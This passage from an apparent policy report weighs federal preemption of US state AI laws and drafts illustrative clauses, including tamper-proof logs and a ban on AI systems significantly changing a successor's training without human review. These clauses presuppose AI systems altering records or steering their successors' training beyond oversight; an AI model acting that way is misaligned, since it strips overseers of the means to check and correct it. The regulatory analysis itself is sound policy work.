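Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters argue that AI models cross state borders and that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In Reason magazine, the policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt said that 50 transparency laws could "actually make models less legible" and preferred a single national law. Fifty reports with different definitions could be harder to interpret than one.

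CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states have mostly adopted modest measures that match what the industry already does, and suggests these laws could be a blueprint for a federal one. That overlap also weakens the complaint that state rules conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and only one state requires an audit. The burden could grow if more states passed laws with different definitions.

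Congress has considered replacing the state laws before agreeing on a full substitute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). OpenAI proposed its own national framework, which would also replace existing state laws with a system that has yet to be built. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out assessments.

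Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework, and only for matters such as testing and incident reports. A federal law that met this standard could still weaken some state rules, because the framework gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the law could replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. In October, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended narrow preemption by pointing to federal rules on nuclear safety and medical devices. His statement appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which argues that the draft bill fell short of the very strong standard needed to justify overriding the states.

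A federal minimum that lets states go further avoids this loss but gives companies less uniform rules. Amodei favoured such a minimum in November. New York and Illinois already offer a compromise that needs no preemption: they let their officials accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so the terms of any bargain may change.

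### Illustrative clauses

The following clauses illustrate how the parts could fit together. A real statute would need much more detail, including definitions and an appeals process. The compute trigger determines who must keep records and accept inspections, while the prohibition applies to everyone.

**Compute trigger**

> 1. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general AI model, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, shall register with the Department, keep logs that its researchers and AI systems cannot alter, and admit inspectors at any time.

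Developers will try to stay just below the compute thresholds. Distillation makes this easier, as the start-up showed. The start-up would still have to obey the next clause, but nobody would be inspecting it.

**Prohibited act**

> 2. No person shall allow an AI system to make a significant change to the training of a more capable successor unless a named employee has reviewed the change and had the time, information and authority to reject it.

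The main risk is still the token reviewer, who can spend ten minutes on a change without understanding it. The Department would also have to publish examples of what counts as "significant", or the clause might prohibit ordinary work.

**Penalty**

> 3. A company that breaks section 2 shall pay a fine of up to 60% of its yearly turnover, yearly research spending or market value, whichever is highest. A person who recklessly causes the breach is liable to up to five years in prison. Compliance with this Act is not a defence to a claim for damages.

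The fine deters only a company with enough to lose. With a 20% chance of punishment, the company worth $100 billion would expect to pay up to $12 billion, more than the $10 billion it could gain. The company worth $30 billion would expect to pay at most $3.6 billion, so only the prison term or a higher chance of detection could deter it.

**Review date**

> 4. On 1 January and 1 July each year, the Department shall review the figures in section 1 and publish its reasons for keeping or changing them. It may change a figure by no more than a factor of three at each review.

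If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of about 2.4 between six-monthly reviews, and the Department could lower the threshold to match. At ten times a year, it falls by a factor of about 3.2, slightly more than the clause allows. The clause is more likely to fail because officials leave the threshold unchanged at each review to avoid a dispute with the companies.
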